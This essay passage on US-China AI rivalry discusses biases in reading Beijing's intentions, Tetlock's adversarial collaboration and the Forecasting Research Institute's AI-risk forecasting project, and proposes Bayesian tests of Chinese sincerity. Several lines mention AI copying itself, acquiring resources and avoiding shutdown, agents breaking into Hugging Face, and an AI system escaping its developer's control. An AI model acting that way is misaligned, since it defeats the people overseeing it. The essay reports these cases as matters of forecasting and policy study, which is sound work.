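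The reputations of Tetlock's experts depended on their opinions, as those of many AI specialists do, so his results probably apply here better than the surveys do. But AI specialists have had to revise their views often and in public as the technology changed. Amodei changed his mind about slowing down within three years, though he did so because of how the technology developed, and people may find that easier than admitting they misread an adversary.

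### The same mistake in reverse

Advocates of cooperation can fool themselves just as thoroughly. *The Mirror-Image Fallacy* (Baroch, 1982), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, is a long complaint about American hopes for the Soviet Union. It dismisses the 1960s idea that the two systems were converging as a "myth" and the détente of the 1970s as an "illusion". The fallacy is assuming that the other government thinks much as one's own does.

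Baroch had reason for his view, since the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan less than three years earlier. But anyone who took his argument too far would have found it hard to recognise that Mikhail Gorbachev was different. Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and signed a major arms treaty with Reagan two years later.

In the argument about AI, an advocate who reverses the bad faith model takes every Chinese warning as sincere and blames every Chinese acceleration on American pressure. Such an advocate would attribute Beijing's subsidies for Huawei to export controls. If Washington lifted the controls and Chinese labs built enormous clusters, the advocate would say that America's lead had frightened them. Nothing Beijing did could then count against claim (b), that its leaders would accept losses to prevent a catastrophe.

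The second part is often correct. Export controls clearly strengthened China's wish to make its own chips. It is fair to ask an advocate how Beijing would behave if the pressure eased, and there was a small test of this in 2026. Washington began to license H200 chips in January, and Beijing neither slowed its labs nor gave up its plans for Chinese chips. Somebody who blames American pressure for the race should have expected a little more change, but only a little, because the licences came with strict terms.

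### Reactions to the events of 2026

If these habits are widespread, they should be visible in what people published about the year's main events.

| Event in 2026 | If Beijing can do nothing right | If Beijing can do nothing wrong | A published reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qiushi* warns that AI could threaten human survival | A show put on for Trump's visit | The leadership is frightened | Sheehan: the strongest such language in so authoritative an outlet |
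| Beijing keeps 600,000 H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong | China is weak and hiding it | China is holding back | Bessent: China wants its own chips and is probably many years behind |
| Beijing won't discuss a slowdown | The concern was never real | Americans insulted China | A letter in The Straits Times: Amodei's words made talks unrealistic |
| The governments agree on an incident channel | A way to play for time | The start of a treaty | Amodei: welcome, but keep the export controls |

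Bessent sounds a little like Dulles in taking a refusal to buy American chips as a sign of backwardness. He was probably right about the motive, though, so a reading can fit the bad faith model and still be correct. The letter comes closest to the mirror image, since it attributes Chinese reluctance to an American's choice of words. Sheehan and Amodei don't fit either pattern. Sheehan described how strong the language was without claiming that the Politburo had adopted it, and Amodei gave the White House credit for a deal with a government he distrusts.

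Four reactions are too few to prove anything, and people who write for publication are probably more careful than people arguing in a meeting. A better test would track how one person responds to both good and bad news. Alex Colville, who doubts that Beijing means the same thing by safety as Americans do, at least reports both. His newsletter covered both Moonshot's removal of dangerous data from a model's training and the model's skill at cyberattacks.

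The year's clearest example of a bad faith model may have been Chinese. An American slowdown would cost American companies a great deal, so an offer to accept one should have some credibility under the theory of costly signals. China's foreign ministry called it fearmongering, and state media called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook. Beijing had reason to be suspicious, because Amodei also wanted tighter export controls. But if Chinese officials would dismiss even a real American pause, an American government can't expect much of a response to one.

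### Twenty-two forecasters look for a question

Tetlock has also worked on a remedy called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and then agree in advance on what evidence would move each of them. Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues tried it on the danger of AI itself in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023.

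The team recruited 22 people, 11 worried about AI and 11 sceptical. The worried group's median forecast was a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse with no recovery) by 2100. The sceptics' median was 0.1%. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting world events.

Over the eight-week project, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. They argued in an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas for a "crux", which here means a question that events will usually settle by 2030 and whose answer should change somebody's forecast for 2100. Every two weeks the organisers turned about 11 of the best ideas into forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten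 minutes on each. They spent about an hour on each of the four most promising questions.

Participants estimated how likely a yes was and what they would then think about 2100. The organisers could use these answers to calculate how useful a question was. In one of their illustrations, a worried person starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 25%, as the rule about expected evidence requires.

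The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change largely to how governments and the public were responding to AI, then in the news because of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own numbers, learning the answer would shrink the gap for a typical pair by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

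This is less damning than it sounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that if a single question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. The measure also gives little credit to events that would completely change someone's mind but probably won't happen, such as, for a hawk, a Chinese order halting a lab.

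Three other results bear on the dispute about China. The questions that would move one group were mostly different from those that would move the other, so a single test may not change the minds of both hawks and advocates. Popular topics, such as AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, were weak cruxes, and speeches by Chinese officials might well be weak cruxes too. For both groups, one of the most informative things to learn was whether their own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people assume that a trusted colleague who changes their mind must have learned something.

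The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, and readers of the institute's post disagreed about what this showed. One commenter suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue this way, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but said the worried group's failure to persuade people with such good records was still a very strong sign that its argument was weak.

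The project had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so we can't infer from it how most people would behave. Open Philanthropy funded the project and suggested many of the worried participants, and there was no comparison group that skipped the discussions. The largest uncertainty is whether participants will change their minds in 2030 as they said they would, which many of the experts Tetlock studied earlier did not do.

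Scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration in their own research disputes report slightly more encouraging results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. A similar result could help hawks and advocates, who might find, for instance, that they agree China's leaders are afraid and disagree only about what those leaders would give up.

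### Three tests written out in advance

Nobody seems to have run such a project on China's intentions. It might go better than the one on AI risk, because both camps already fear AI and the relevant events could happen within two years rather than by 2100.

The questions should be about conduct. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how governments misread each other, defined a state's intentions as how it expects to act in future situations, and noted that an actor may not know what he will do. Xi may not know whether he would stop DeepSeek from training a dangerous model. If he doesn't know, the two camps are arguing about something that isn't settled yet, and the best they can do is watch what he does.

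Wording a criterion clearly is harder than it seems. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post couldn't tell whether a criterion meant something fairly modest or an AI that could infiltrate secure computing clusters, a task he thought would take a team of human engineers. The attack on Hugging Face would raise a similar problem for the METR question. The agents broke in and worked together, but people could argue for months over whether they had acquired resources or avoided a shutdown.

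Here is one way to write the three most promising tests of claim (b), each with a deadline of 31 December 2028.

| Test | What counts as a yes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A lab halted on safety grounds | A Chinese state body stops one of ten named developers from training or releasing a model for at least 90 days, and cites a failed test for loss of control or weapons knowledge | Three analysts: each camp picks one, and those two pick the third |
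| A site visit accepted | Foreign evaluators spend five working days at an agreed data centre, with sensitive equipment covered | The same three, after interviewing the evaluators |
| Prompt notice of an incident | Beijing tells Washington, within 30 days of the event, that an AI system escaped its developer's control, before any foreigner knew | Two former officials, one from each camp, with access to the incident channel's records |

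The second test applies only if Washington asks for the visit by the end of 2027 and offers the same in the United States, since Beijing can't accept a request that nobody has made. The 30 days in the third test cover delay by the lab as well as by Beijing. This is a little unfair to Beijing, but outsiders can check when an escape happened more easily than when a minister heard of it.

Each camp then writes down how likely a yes is if claim (b) is true and how likely if it is false. The numbers below are illustrative. The hawk starts at 10% and the advocate at 60%.

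| Test | Who | Yes, if (b) is true | Yes, if (b) is false | Overall chance of a yes | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Hawk | 30% | 5% | 8% | 40% | 8% |
| Halt | Advocate | 40% | 5% | 26% | 92% | 49% |
| Visit | Hawk | 70% | 25% | 30% | 24% | 4% |
| Visit | Advocate | 70% | 15% | 48% | 88% | 35% |
| Notice | Hawk | 24% | 2.4% | 5% | 53% | 8% |
| Notice | Advocate | 24% | 2.4% | 15% | 94% | 54% |

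The hawk's first row comes from multiplying his 10% by 30% and his remaining 90% by 5%, which gives 3% and 4.5%. He therefore puts the total chance of a halt at 7.5%. If a halt happens, his belief rises from 10% to 3 divided by 7.5, or 40%.

The hawk gives a cynical government a better chance of accepting a visit than the advocate does, because he thinks it could show inspectors a clean site and do the real work elsewhere. An accepted visit would therefore widen the gap between them from 50 points to 64, and a refusal would narrow it to 30. Anyone hoping to win hawks over with a visit would benefit from knowing this before spending two years negotiating one. The advocate could ask what would lower the hawk's 25% estimate, and the hawk might reply that he would want to choose the site himself.

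Both people have a selfish reason to take part, because each expects the first test to bring the other closer to their own view. The advocate thinks a halt is fairly likely, so she expects the test to leave the hawk at about 16% on average. The hawk thinks a halt is unlikely and expects the test to leave the advocate at about 52%.

By the invented estimates of the hawk and the advocate, the first test would shrink the gap between them from 50 points to between 42 and 44. That is two or three times the proportional improvement that real forecasters got from one of their best questions, so the invented estimates are probably too hopeful. Real hawks and advocates would likely give estimates that made each event less informative.

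The three tests overlap as evidence. A government that turned away inspectors to protect its secrets would probably also be reluctant to report its accidents, so the second refusal would be weaker evidence than the first. If all three tests came back as no, multiplying the ratios would lower the advocate's estimate from 60% to about 21%, which is probably too large a drop. The institute had the same difficulty and listed the links between its questions as an unsolved problem.

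Some people will refuse to give a single number, and they have a point. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that most uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance, which a single probability describes badly. If all we know about a die is that at least one and at most four of its sides have a star, the chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. A hawk could likewise say that a cynical government has between a 2% and a 15% chance of ordering a halt. If he gives a sincere government a 30% chance, then after a halt he would put the probability that the government is sincere between 18% and 63%. That is a wide range, but he couldn't afterwards claim that the halt was no evidence of sincerity.

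Tetlock's list of excuses is useful when drafting the rules. An order that almost took effect counts as a no, and so does one that arrives in January 2029, though the two camps can write a new question for the following years. A war over Taiwan cancels all three tests because the camps agreed to that beforehand. Anyone who thinks of another exception can add it until the questions are final.

Because people watch their peers, forecasts from a few hawks and advocates whom others trust would be more useful than a large survey. Those people also have the most to lose by changing their minds in public. The institute published its participants' forecasts under aliases, which helped them speak freely but meant that nobody could follow a named person's example. The judges could instead keep named forecasts sealed until the deadline and then publish them together, so that no one would have to defend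 a forecast for two years before finding out whether it was accurate.
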